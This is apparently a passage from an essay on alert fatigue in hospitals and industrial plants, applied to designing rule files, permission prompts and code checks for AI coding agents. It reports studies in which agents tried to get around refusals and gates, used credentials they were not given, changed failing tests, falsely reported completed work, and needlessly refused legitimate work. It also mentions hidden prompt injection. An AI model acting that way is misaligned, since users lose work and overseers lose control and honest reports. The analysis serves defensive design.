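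Brigham and Women's outpatient clinics used the three levels until 2015, when the hospital moved to a commercial records system. The new system also ranked interactions in three tiers, but the tiers differed only in colour, icon and label, and alerts in all three interrupted the user. After the change, interruptive alerts rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, and acceptance of middle-tier alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%.

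The new system had a larger database, with more interactions of little importance, but that can't be the whole explanation because acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs. For omeprazole with the antidepressant citalopram, it fell from 29.6% to 8.9%. Nine months after the change, the hospital switched off the lowest tier, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%.

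Cutting the number of alerts therefore recovered little of what the clinics had lost. Losing the hard stop explains the fall in the top tier but not in the middle one. The new system also showed alerts at the end of the ordering process, when prescribers had already done most of the work, and let them dismiss a whole batch with one click. Nobody tested these features separately. Still, a ranking shown only as a colour or label did badly here, and "CRITICAL" in a rule file is also only a label.

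### Making an override harder

A hospital that doesn't want to block an order outright can make the alert harder to override. How much harder seems to matter a good deal. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010) tested a mild version, an alert that clinicians had to respond to, on orders combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Requiring a response made no detectable difference. Clinicians left the drug unordered after 25% of the alerts that required a response (114 of 464) and 28% of the passive commercial alerts (154 of 560).

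Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan went much further. A physician who wanted to override a contraindication had to contact a hospital pharmacist for a password, which changed every day. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) covers a year of these alerts. The log contained 1,449 alerts, which the researchers reduced to 170 cases by merging repeats for the same patient, physician and pair of drugs. Physicians cancelled the order in 59 cases and obtained a password in 111 (65.3%).

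The physicians who overrode the warning had telephoned a pharmacist, so they knew about it and were hardly careless. Nasuhara and colleagues reviewed the patients' records up to 28 months later and found no incidents caused by the combinations. But with only 111 cases, the true rate of harm could have been as high as about 2.7%, at 95% confidence. The hospital had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the 59 cancellations the password caused. Physicians also had to select a reason, and nearly all selected "others".

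Strom and colleagues ran the strongest test of a block, a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals published in 2010. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe it in detail in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. The trial concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. For half of the 1,971 clinicians, the software blocked an order for the second drug. The alert told them they could telephone the pharmacy if the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could also override the block by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The other half worked under the existing policy, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the risk.

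The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the blocked group and on 13.5% of the 148 corresponding occasions in the other group. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

The block also delayed treatment for four of the 52 patients involved in the blocked group's alerts. One received the antibiotic three days late, a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive, and two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Strom and Schinnar report no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's review board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The same board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to leave the other group without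 the block.

The trial didn't establish whether the block prevented more harm than it caused, because the researchers did not follow up the bleeding risk in patients who received both drugs. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the hospitals then relied on calls from pharmacists, and about 300 patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reason.

Part of the block's advantage may also come from a weak comparison. In the Boston practices, this pair triggered a Level 2 alert, and clinicians accepted 93 of the 208 alerts for the double-strength tablets (45%), even though they could override an alert just by giving a reason. The 45% and the 57% are not strictly comparable, because one study covered outpatients and the other inpatients, and they measured success differently. But an ordinary interruptive alert might have achieved much of the block's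 effect without the delays.

### The same choice for an agent

An author can deliver a rule to an agent in three similar ways.

| | Written rule | Request for approval | Code check that blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical counterpart | Passive note | Interruptive alert | Hard stop |
| Who decides in the end | The agent | A person | Whoever wrote the check |
| Main way it fails | The agent overlooks or misreads it | The person approves without reading | It stops legitimate work or misses a case |

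The middle column is the loosest match. A clinical alert interrupts the person who is acting, but a request for approval interrupts somebody else, who may know less about the task than the agent does. The request is closer to the call to the pharmacist. Software can pause the agent for approval before every action of a given type, or a written rule can require the agent to ask. With a written rule, nobody receives a request unless the agent recognises that the rule applies.

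A code check can show the agent why a test failed so that it can correct the work, or it can block an action but include a way for a person to lift the block. The message matters in both cases, because an agent that receives only "denied" has to guess and may guess badly. The message in the Philadelphia alert identified the problem and the drug to stop, and included whom to call if the order was necessary.

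### Prose compared with code

Code has generally worked better in tests of the two forms. *ContextCov* (2026), which turns instructions from rule files into checks that a program can run, raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. This cut violations by nearly two thirds, to 11.7%. *AgentSpec* (2025) is a language in which an author writes each rule as a triggering event, a condition to test and a response, such as stopping the action or asking a person to inspect it. Its rules prevented unsafe actions by coding agents in over 90% of test cases.

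Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared written boundaries with coded ones. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) worked on tasks that tempted them to cross one of four boundaries by getting around a service's refusal, carrying out a destructive operation, following an instruction planted in material they read, or using an outside package that the task did not need. They worked with no rule file, a file that stated the boundary, or a neutral file of about the same length. For the first three boundaries, Dhuri also built a gate, a filter without a language model that blocked forbidden requests to the mock service.

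Agents attempted prohibited requests in 5 of the 90 runs with the gate, and the gate blocked every attempt. All five were OpenCode runs, three without the rule file and two with it. With the neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the mock service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service itself rejected them in three of those runs.

By mistake, Dhuri ran the first two conditions only behind the gate at these three boundaries. The results therefore don't show how often an agent with the rule file would have crossed if nothing had stopped it, and three attempts against two is no evidence either way. Like the 100% acceptance in Boston, the gate's perfect record is a result of its design. A secondary result suggests that the written rule may have had some effect. Without the file, OpenCode used a credential it had not been given in all five runs. With the file, no such use reached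 the service, though the gate stopped one attempt. This comparison covers only one agent, with five runs in each condition.

The same study gives a clearer example of how agents can read the same rule differently. On ordinary programming tasks, the file required a unique key for any request that someone might send twice, such as a payment, so that the repeat would have no effect. It also told the agent to implement exactly what the task asked. When the two rules conflicted, three agents followed the task. Codex added the key to parts of the program the task had not mentioned, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

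Codex's reading is defensible, because the file also said to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. Anyone writing the rule as a code check would have had to decide beforehand which requests needed a key. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the task was complete and the tests passed. Its own tests had passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did. An instruction to "confirm that you followed all the rules" would not prevent this, because the agent would report success by its own reading of the rules.

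### False alarms and gaps

A code check can be wrong every time it fires. Separately from the gate, Dhuri ran programs that looked for certain bugs in the finished code. They flagged 31 places, and Dhuri, reading each one without knowing which condition it came from, judged all 31 to be false alarms. In 14 of them, the program flagged an exact comparison between payment identifiers, apparently because the same file also contained decimal amounts. If these programs had blocked the work, they would have done so only over false alarms and prevented no bugs.

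Even an accurate check can raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 breaks a rule, and the check catches 99% of violations but also stops 1% of legitimate actions. Out of 100,000 actions, it stops 99 violations and 999 legitimate actions, so only about one block in 11 is correct. If it stopped only 0.01% of legitimate actions, about ten blocks in 11 would be correct. An author should therefore have a new check only record what it would have blocked, and read that record before letting the check block anything.

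Checks also leave gaps. Dhuri points out that the gate worked because its rules could list each boundary in advance, and that it does not protect boundaries that a team cannot list. The fourth boundary, the unneeded package, had no gate. A team that replaces a broad written rule with a narrow check may end up with less protection, even if the check always works. Keeping a short written rule alongside the check restores some of that protection. It also tells the agent about the boundary before it wastes time on attempts that the check will block. In one of Dhuri's runs, the gate refused seven of the agent's requests.

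### Every "ask first" is an alert for somebody

A rule such as "Ask before deleting anything" lets the agent do legitimate work without trusting it completely, but someone has to answer each request. If a specification has a few such rules and the agent works quickly, a programmer receives a stream of interruptive alerts, much as a physician does.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts, the requests that its coding agent makes before taking certain actions. This is almost the same as the 92% of interaction alerts that physicians overrode at Medina, and in both cases the person let the action go ahead. It is tempting to conclude that users have stopped reading, but the approval rate alone can't show that. Let $h$ be the share of requests that a fully informed user would refuse, $d$ the chance that the actual user refuses one of those, and $f$ the chance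 that they refuse a harmless one. The approval rate is then

$$A = 1 - hd - (1-h)f.$$

Many combinations give 93%.

| User | Requests that deserve refusal ($h$) | Refuses those ($d$) | Refuses harmless ones ($f$) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and is always right | 7% | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| Misses half of the bad requests | 14% | 50% | 0% | 93% |
| Refuses at random without reading | 1% | 7% | 7% | 93% |

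If the agent almost always asks to do sensible things, a careful user will approve almost everything. The high approval rate is then a sign that the prompts interrupt too often, whether or not the user reads them. To find out whether users read the prompts, a team would have to measure $d$, for instance by including test requests that a careful reader ought to refuse but that do no harm if approved. A user who approves long commands within half a second probably isn't reading them.

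Plant limits on alarm rates give a rough sense of the load. A programmer supervising three agents that each ask five times in ten minutes would receive 15 requests, which would count as an alarm flood in a plant. A permission prompt usually takes far less time to handle than a plant alarm, so the programmer can probably manage more. But some requests take longer than they appear to. Judging whether a database migration is safe may require reading the whole change.

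A written instruction to ask for approval is also unreliable. In Dhuri's tests of the destructive operation, the rule file required confirmation from a second person. Agents sought confirmation in 8 of 15 runs with that file and in 11 of 15 without any file. The difference could easily be chance, and Dhuri made most of these counts after learning which runs had the file. Still, the results give no sign that the written rule made agents ask more often. Software should request any approval that really matters.

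### Comparing the costs

The priority grid shows which rules deserve strong protection, but a block isn't automatically the right form for the highest class. Consider the actions that a check would flag. Suppose a share $p$ of them are harmful and each harmful one costs $L$ if it goes ahead. Blocking a legitimate action costs $B$. Asking costs $r$ for the person's time, and the person refuses a harmful action with probability $d$ and approves all the legitimate ones. The expected cost per flagged action is then

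- $pL$ if the written rule is the only protection and the action goes ahead,
- $r+p(1-d)L$ if a person has to approve it,
- $(1-p)B$ if the check blocks it.

In this invented example, one flagged action in ten is harmful, a wrongful block wastes 30 minutes, and reading a request takes one minute. The table shows the expected loss in minutes.

| Loss from a harmful action | Let it go ahead | Ask someone who catches 80% | Ask someone who catches 50% | Block |
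|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 | 2.2 | 4 | 27 |
| 10 hours | 60 | 13 | 31 | 27 |
| 100 hours | 600 | 121 | 301 | 27 |

For a loss of one hour, asking for approval is best and a block would be worse than doing nothing. For a loss of 100 hours, a block is clearly best. In the case in between, the best choice depends on how attentive the approver is. If fatigue reduces the share of harmful actions they catch from 80% to 50%, blocking is better. Each additional request may tire the approver further, so adding approvals for minor matters could make the important ones less effective.

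The calculation leaves out the agent's ability to find another way. If a refused agent can complete the task safely by a different route, $B$ is small and a block is attractive much earlier. The Philadelphia trial shows that $B$ can also be large for a few cases and close to zero for the rest, so an average hides the harm to a patient who needed the drug that day. Where some exceptions are urgent, the author needs a quick way for a person to lift the block. If nobody could answer a request for approval before the damage occurred, the request can work only if the action waits for the answer. Plants similarly leave faults that develop in seconds to an automatic interlock.

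### Rules that need judgment

A program can enforce a rule only if it can recognise a violation from what it can inspect. It can enforce "Do not edit files in the generated folder" by checking the file's path, but it can't enforce "Do not make unnecessary changes", because necessity depends on what the user wanted. Many rules have some parts that a program can check and others that it can't.

| Rule | What code can check | What still needs judgment |
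|---|---|---|
| Run the tests before finishing | Whether they ran and passed | Whether they test the right thing |
| Never publish customer records | Account numbers and known fields | A description that identifies someone |
| Do not refactor unrelated code | How many files and lines changed | Which changes are unrelated |
| Explain risky design choices to the user | Whether an explanation is present | Whether it is honest and clear |
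| Ask if the request is ambiguous | Very little | Whether the request is ambiguous |

Code can often enforce a substitute for the rule, such as a limit of 300 changed lines in place of the ban on unrelated refactoring. The substitute will stop some legitimate large changes and allow some small unrelated ones, so it works better as a trigger for approval requests than as a block. A second language model can also review an action against a rule that needs judgment. This leaves people with less to review, but the second model can misread the rule just as the first can, so its reviews are less predictable than a code check.

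The Philadelphia alert divided a single rule in this way. Software could recognise the two drugs and accept one specific exception from a menu, but it could not recognise an "urgent need" for the antibiotic, so the alert sent those cases to a pharmacist. An author can divide a rule about production data similarly. A code check blocks deletion unless the database is on a list of disposable copies, and a person decides about any other exception. The specification still has to explain in prose what the data is for, because the agent has to plan its work before it reaches the check or the person.

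## Showing a rule only when it applies

An alarm can pass every test in rationalization and still be useless at certain times. While a pump is running, a low-flow alarm may mean that a pipe is blocked and the pump will overheat. Once an operator has switched the pump off, low flow is expected and the operator doesn't need to act. Plants therefore silence alarms in some conditions. People who write agent specifications can similarly keep a rule out of the model's context until a task needs it.

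### How plants silence an alarm and bring it back

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), an accident report, describes three methods from ISA-18.2.

| Method | What silences the alarm | What brings it back |
|---|---|---|
| State-based alarm | Control logic, when equipment enters a state such as "shut down" | The equipment leaves that state |
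| Logical suppression | Control logic, when other alarms make this one redundant | The other alarms clear |
| Shelving | The operator, for an alarm they already know about | Usually a timer |

It is safer to silence the pump's low-flow alarm only after an operator has commanded the pump to stop. If the logic silenced the alarm whenever the motor stopped, it would also silence it when the motor failed in normal running, which is when the operator needs it. After a restart, the logic can restore the alarm following a fixed delay, say 30 seconds. If it waited for normal flow instead, a pipe that became blocked while the pump was off would keep the alarm silent for good.

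ISA (2024) lists state-based alarms and most suppression by design among its "enhanced and advanced" methods, which use additional logic, programming or models. Each added condition can be wrong, so it makes sense to remove unnecessary alarms first.

Shelving needs no such logic, because the operator decides at the time whether to hide an alarm. As safeguards, the system restores the alarm after a set time, and operators may not shelve certain high-priority or safety alarms.

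### The shelved alarms at Toledo

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers who worked there. Naphtha, a flammable liquid, had overflowed from a tower into a drum meant for fuel gas. While the brothers were draining the drum, naphtha ran onto the ground and its vapour ignited. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reconstructed the hour before the fire.

| Time | Event |
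|---|---|
| 5:41 pm | An operator opens a valve that sends naphtha to the tower, to relieve another vessel |
| 5:53 pm | Two high-level alarms on the tower sound |
| 6:06 pm | An operator shelves both |
| 6:09 pm | Naphtha starts to flow into the fuel gas drum |
| 6:10 pm | High-level alarms on the drum sound |
| 6:30 pm | A gas detector near the drum passes its alarm limit, but no alarm sounds in the control room |
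| 6:46 pm | The vapour ignites |
| 7:04 pm | An operator closes the valve |

The control room had sent naphtha to the tower on purpose, so the operator may have thought the alarms gave no new information. Three minutes later the tower was overflowing. The refinery let operators shelve an alarm for up to 12 hours, though some alarms had shorter limits and others could not be shelved. A timer that runs for hours gives little protection when conditions can change within minutes. Restoring the alarm if the level kept rising might have been a better safeguard.

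The Board treats the shelving as a poor response to a high-level alarm, but its main finding on alarms is that the flood of them overwhelmed and distracted operators, who had received more than 3,700 in nearly 12 hours. Other alarms indicated the same problem. The most frequent one in the last 75 minutes warned of high flow into the fuel gas drum and at one point sounded 22 times in a minute, but the Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. Two more alarms therefore probably would not have changed the outcome.

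The gas detector failed differently because a configuration error had disabled its control-room alarm. The readings still appeared on the screen, and a horn sounded outside. A disabled alarm looks the same on the alarm list as one that hasn't been triggered, so operators need a separate list of the alarms that are currently disabled.

The refinery's new owner issued an alarm philosophy in 2023 that lets software suppress alarms after a major event only if they are irrelevant to the operator at that time and suppressing them cannot cause a hazard. The second condition would also suit an agent specification, because an author can easily be wrong about when a rule is relevant.

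### Fewer, more relevant alerts in Dutch intensive care

Hospitals can also tailor alerts to the setting. In an intensive care unit (ICU), staff monitor patients continuously, so they can accept some drug combinations that would be too risky elsewhere. The Dutch national drug interaction database was designed for outpatients and doesn't account for this monitoring.

*The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan to test tailored alerts in nine Dutch ICUs. A panel of intensive-care physicians and hospital pharmacists would identify the interactions that doctors should always avoid or that call for more than standard monitoring. The software would then switch off alerts for the interactions the panel judged irrelevant.

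The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit starts without the change and the units adopt it one after another in random order. Bakker and colleagues chose this design partly because they thought it unethical to take alerts away from units that already relied on them.

The results, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, covered 9,887 patients. With tailored alerts, patients received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, compared with 35.6 in the control periods. The 26% difference shrank to 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%) after adjustment for differences among units and patients. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German review, also reports that patients spent less time in intensive care and that staff appropriately monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations.

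This trial is better evidence than the Boston comparisons of tiered and untiered hospitals because each unit's changeover date was chosen at random, but it does not isolate the effect of removing irrelevant alerts. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the change gave them more warnings. Bakker and colleagues also planned to send every unit two reports on its own drug combinations before the change, which could have influenced prescribing, and everyone knew which system was in use. The main outcome was the number of risky combinations patients received, not the number of patients harmed.

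### Loading a rule by folder, by description or by type of action

The simplest way to make an agent's rule conditional is to tie it to a folder. Some coding agents load a rule file only when they work on files in the same folder, so a team can keep its rules for database changes beside the database scripts. The program matches the file path, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the rule is relevant. But the path, like the stopped motor, is only a proxy for the situation, and an agent that changes the same database with a command typed elsewhere may never load the rule.

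Whether an on-demand instruction, or skill, gets read depends on the model's judgment. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla et al., 2026) describes how this works in four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The agent starts with only the name and description of each skill, and uses them to decide whether the skill is relevant enough to open the full text. The paper cites a finding that 26.4% of skills sampled from public GitHub repositories had no description to guide this choice.

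The saving depends on the size of the text and how often the agent needs it. *Skill Blocks* (2026) found that loading parts of a skill on demand worked best for large skills in long conversations and made little difference for small procedures that the agent always needed. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) loaded all its rules at the start because every rule applied to every coding task.

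Users can also do the equivalent of shelving with an agent's rules, suspending one for a while by saying something like "skip the slow tests while I try this." The rule stays suspended unless somebody specifies when the suspension ends. Toledo suggests ending it at an event, such as the moment before the agent merges its work, instead of after a fixed time.

### AgentGuard step by step

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, combine conditional rules with a routing step in which the agent selects the relevant rules before it uses a tool. They started with 642 recorded failures by coding agents on 382 tasks. They used 461 failures from 282 tasks to write the rules and kept the other 100 tasks for testing.

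The record of each failure included the context, the agent's action, the result, the evidence and the stage of work. Each record then became a rule with five parts. In one example, the agent had to fix a bug without changing the tests, but it changed the failing test instead.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| When | The task is to fix the source code, and a test exposes the bug |
| Do not | Change the test to get around the failure |
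| Unless | The task explicitly asks for a correction to the test |
| Instead | Fix the code and rerun the test |
| Apply at | Changing the project and checking the result |

The form is much like a rationalized alarm. It specifies the condition, the response and, in the "unless" part, when the rule should not trigger. Dai and Wang merged two rules only if they governed the same decision under equivalent conditions and required the same safe response. This reduced 461 candidates to 15 rules.

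The 15 rules fall into five groups by type of work, such as running commands or changing the project. Before the agent uses a tool, a main skill directs it to identify the type of work and load the detailed rule from the matching group. The rules and the steps for loading them are all instructions to the model, so nothing stops the agent from acting if it picks the wrong group or ignores the rule.

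The test used Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Each of the 100 tasks contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, among ordinary work. The agent attempted every task three times with AgentGuard and three times without it.

| Share of 300 runs | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour at any point | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
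| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or dropped needlessly | 0% | 19.3% |
| Success on all counts | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The fall in completed work could be due to chance (p = 0.20), but the rules did cause the needless refusals. The agent gave up on legitimate work in nearly one run in five, even though each rule included an exception and a safe alternative. The average cost per run rose by only 2.5%.

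These results are stronger evidence that the rules help than that loading them only when they apply helps. Dai and Wang compared AgentGuard with no rules, but did not test an agent that had all 15 rules loaded from the start, which might have done as well or better. They also don't report how often the agent loaded the wrong rule or none. In 33 of the 100 tasks, abnormal behaviour occurred both with and without AgentGuard, and the agent may have failed to load the right rule or loaded it and not followed it. The reviewers could also see which runs had the rules. Every task had a planted problem, so 69% is not how often agents fail in everyday use.

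### How often agents fail to load what they need

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured missed loading directly in *Lost in Implicit Routing*. They gave agents tasks for which the relevant skills were known, then added irrelevant skills to the library. The table shows average results across three open-weight models.

| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills that the agent loaded | Runs in which it loaded none |
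|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 67.8% | 13.0% |
| 100 | 52.9% | 27.9% |
| 1,000 | 27.6% | 50.8% |

The steep fall at the bottom of the table matters mostly to people who install skills in bulk. The first two rows are more relevant to an ordinary project. Lee and colleagues report a median of four skills among fairly popular repositories that have more than one. Even when every skill in the library was useful for the task, agents failed to load about a quarter of them.

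Much of this loss came from tasks that needed several skills. When no irrelevant skills were available, agents loaded 91.9% of the skills they needed on tasks with one relevant skill, but only 58.8% on tasks with four or more. On-demand rules may therefore be least reliable when many apply at once, which is also when dilution seems to weaken a long file of permanent rules most.

With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, the same models picked out 73.9% of the needed ones when Liu, Chen and Zhang asked them only to choose. At that library size, adding a separate selection step before the work raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts from 38.6% to 51.6%. The step took a median of 19 seconds. Because it ran before the work began, it left out some skills that the agent needed later. AgentGuard's repeated routing would at least give the agent another chance to get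 what it needs when the work changes.

Agents also failed to load available skills in other tests. In *mimeo* (2026), an agent doing code reviews and similar tasks opened an available skill in 5 of 16 runs. The skills contained profiles of well-known AI researchers, and the answers were about as good without them, so the agent may have been right not to open them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) also reports that agents often fail to load skills that people selected for the task, and that they fail more often when other skills compete with them.

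Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* gives a clearer case of harm. Vercel, which makes the web framework Next.js, tested whether agents would consult documentation on features too new for the models to have learned.

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Documentation as a skill | 53% |
| The skill, plus an instruction to use it | 79% |
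| An index of the documentation, always loaded | 100% |

In a company's own test, the agent never opened the skill in 56% of cases. An explicit instruction in AGENTS.md raised use above 95%, but the result depended on the wording. Telling the agent to explore the project first and then open the skill worked better than telling it that it "MUST" open the skill. The test was probably small, since all the pass rates are consistent with a set of 19 tasks.

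The skills in all these tests were meant to help the agent finish a task. An agent that skips a useful guide may struggle and then look for help, or a strong one may manage without it. In a smaller test by Liu, Chen and Zhang, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded 81.3% of needed skills when no irrelevant ones were available and 30.9% when 1,000 were, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. An agent that fails to load a privacy rule has no such difficulty with the task. It can finish the work and pass the tests while writing a customer's name to the log. Missed loading could therefore be more common for safety rules than for guides, though none of these studies measured it.

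### What a missed load costs

A conditional rule delivers its worth per session, the $V_i$ defined earlier, only if it loads. If it loads with probability $r_i$ on the occasions when it applies, missed loading loses $(1-r_i)V_i$ per session. Let $s_i$ be what the author saves per session by not always loading the rule, in tokens and in better compliance with other rules. Making the rule conditional pays if

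$$(1-r_i)\,V_i < s_i.$$

This assumes that the agent follows the rule equally well in both forms once the rule is in the context. If the agent follows a rule better when it has just read it, the conditional form has a further advantage.

The three rules in this example are invented. A long procedure for writing release notes applies in one session in 50, prevents a mistake in 80% of those, and each mistake wastes 15 minutes. A ban on deleting databases that hold real data applies in one session in 100, prevents a deletion in 5% of those, and each deletion wastes 100 hours. A ban on putting customer details in logs, bug reports or test files applies in one session in 20, prevents a leak in 5% of those, and each leak also wastes 100 hours. Except for the percentages, the figures in the table are in minutes per session.

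| Rule | Worth | Loads when needed | Lost through missed loading | Saved by loading on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release notes | 0.24 | 90% | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Deleting databases | 3 | 95% | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Customer details | 15 | 50% | 7.5 | 0.1 |

The release-notes procedure clearly belongs in a skill because it is long, the user asks for it by name, and a mistake does little harm. The rule about customer details should always be loaded. The decision about the database rule is less certain, since a small error in the estimates would reverse it.

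### Rules that should never be conditional

A rule whose trigger is hard to recognise has a low $r_i$, and a violation that nobody can undo usually has a high loss. The author should always load a rule with both properties, provided that the written rule changes what the agent does.

| When the rule applies | The damage can be undone | The damage can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| A program can tell | Load it by folder or as a skill | Use a code check and keep a short rule always loaded |
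| Only judgment can tell | Use a skill with a clear description | Always load the rule |

The rule about customer details belongs in the bottom right corner because those details can turn up in almost any task, and a request to "fix the login error" gives no sign that a privacy rule might apply. A rule against obeying instructions hidden in a web page or an email belongs there too. An attacker will try to make those instructions look like an ordinary part of the task, so the agent may not notice any reason to open the rule.

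An author can split a long rule into a sentence that is always loaded and a procedure that loads on demand. The sentence might be "Before sending any file outside the company, open the disclosure procedure and follow it." Vercel's index was a form of this, since it listed where to find the documents but not their contents. If breaking the rule would do lasting damage, the sentence should include the prohibition itself, so that the agent still has it when it fails to open the procedure.

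Before moving an important rule out of the main file, the author should measure how often it loads. Lee and colleagues plan to use a skill in their experiments only if the agent opens it in all 60 trial runs. That result would show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 95%. Showing that the rate is above 99% would take about 300 runs without a miss. Repeating one prompt 300 times would show only that the rule loads for that prompt, so the trials should include tasks where the request doesn't make the need for the rule obvious.

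## Removing rules without losing the important ones

Whether to delete a warning that people often ignore depends on whether they are right to ignore it. Deleting the most ignored warnings is the quickest way to shrink a system that has too many, but clinicians override so many alerts that in a hospital this could remove nearly all of them.

### When an override is a mistake

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied alert overrides at 36 primary-care practices in the Boston network that used three levels of alert. From 2009 to 2011, the software showed 24,849 drug-interaction alerts, and prescribers overrode 60% of them. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, 496 in total. An expert panel judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate. In the other 158, the drug combination put the patient at risk,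 for instance of a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 cases) or too much serotonin (34 cases).

The panel judged mainly whether the pair of drugs was acceptable, so a reviewer then checked the records for what the prescribers did next. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but only 43 of those patients were monitored that way. The physicians at Medina most often chose the same reason, which these figures make less reassuring. However, the sample came from the prescribers who overrode the most alerts, so prescribers in general may have done better.

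A hospital that deleted the most overridden alerts in this sample would have lost some important ones. The second most common group covered combinations of drugs such as sildenafil, for erectile dysfunction, with drugs such as tamsulosin, for an enlarged prostate. The panel judged overriding the sildenafil and tamsulosin alert inappropriate because the pair can cause dangerously low blood pressure.

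A study by Nanji and colleagues, included in the review by Poly and colleagues, allows a more direct test because it reports both the override rate and the reviewers' verdict for several types of alert.

| Subject of the alert | Share that prescribers overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Allergy to the drug | 77% | 92% |
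| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate of a current drug | 29% | 82% |

Prescribers overrode the kidney and allergy alerts about equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney ones. Deleting every type of alert with an override rate above 75% would therefore have removed the kidney alerts, which should have been kept, along with the allergy alerts.

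Across all the studies in the review, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and for drug interactions alone from 0% to 95%. Some of that spread must come from the reviewers' criteria. Nanji and colleagues covered outpatient alerts from the same three years as Slight and colleagues and found the same 60.2% override rate for interactions. Nanji also worked on Slight's study, so the two probably drew on the same alerts. Yet one set of reviewers judged 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate, and the other judged 68% appropriate. A hospital should define "appropriate" before using such reviews to decide which alerts to delete.

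The evidence on harm is consistent but thin. Poly and colleagues list adverse drug events as increased after inappropriate overrides in all five studies that examined them, but their table doesn't give the size of the increase. Three of the five studies took place in intensive care, where patients are more fragile than in a family practice.

### Twenty-four clinicians and twenty-four alerts

Another approach is to ask the people who see the alerts. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) began with one month of overrides at a hospital that used the Dutch drug database. Of 86 different interaction alerts, 24 accounted for 72% of the interaction overrides. The researchers asked each of 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists which of these 24 the whole hospital could safely switch off.

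Most respondents wanted to switch off some alerts, but there was no alert that all of them agreed to switch off. The most popular candidate had the support of 13 of the 24. Unanimity is a very strict test, since 24 people who each independently approve with 90% probability would all approve only 8% of the time. But requiring a two-thirds majority would also have removed nothing here.

Respondents' reasons help explain this. They often said that an alert was well known, that it wasn't serious, that it required no further action, or that they already monitored the effect or intended it. Several of these reasons depend on the reader or the ward rather than the alert. A cardiologist may know an interaction well that a surgeon sees only twice a year. One department may measure the relevant blood value every morning, while another has no fixed schedule. Specialists also disagreed with others in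 their own specialty.

Respondents were more likely to recommend switching off the alerts that prescribers overrode more often, so their opinions were not fully independent of the override counts. Van der Sijs and colleagues doubted that some of the reasons were safe. They suggested studying alerts that depend on the prescriber's specialty or stay in the background while the patient's measurements are within limits.

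Rules are also hard to remove from a file that several agents share. Codex and the other agents in Dhuri's tests interpreted the same rule differently, so a rule that one agent no longer needs may still be useful to another.

### Pruning at Vanderbilt

*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, by McCoy, Russo and colleagues, describes a more successful programme, Clickbusters, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The hospital had 419 alerts, which fired 488,425 times a week, and 42,982 of those firings interrupted users. In two three-month rounds, volunteers reviewed 84 alerts in detail. Weekly firings fell by more than 70,000, or 15.43%.

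The programme used override counts to choose which alerts to examine. Each alert or group of related alerts received a burden score equal to its total firings plus ten times its interruptive overrides. The flu vaccination alerts fired 39,740 times and clinicians overrode 6,681 interruptive ones, for a score of 106,550. A high score meant that a review could save a lot of trouble, but the alert could still be correct.

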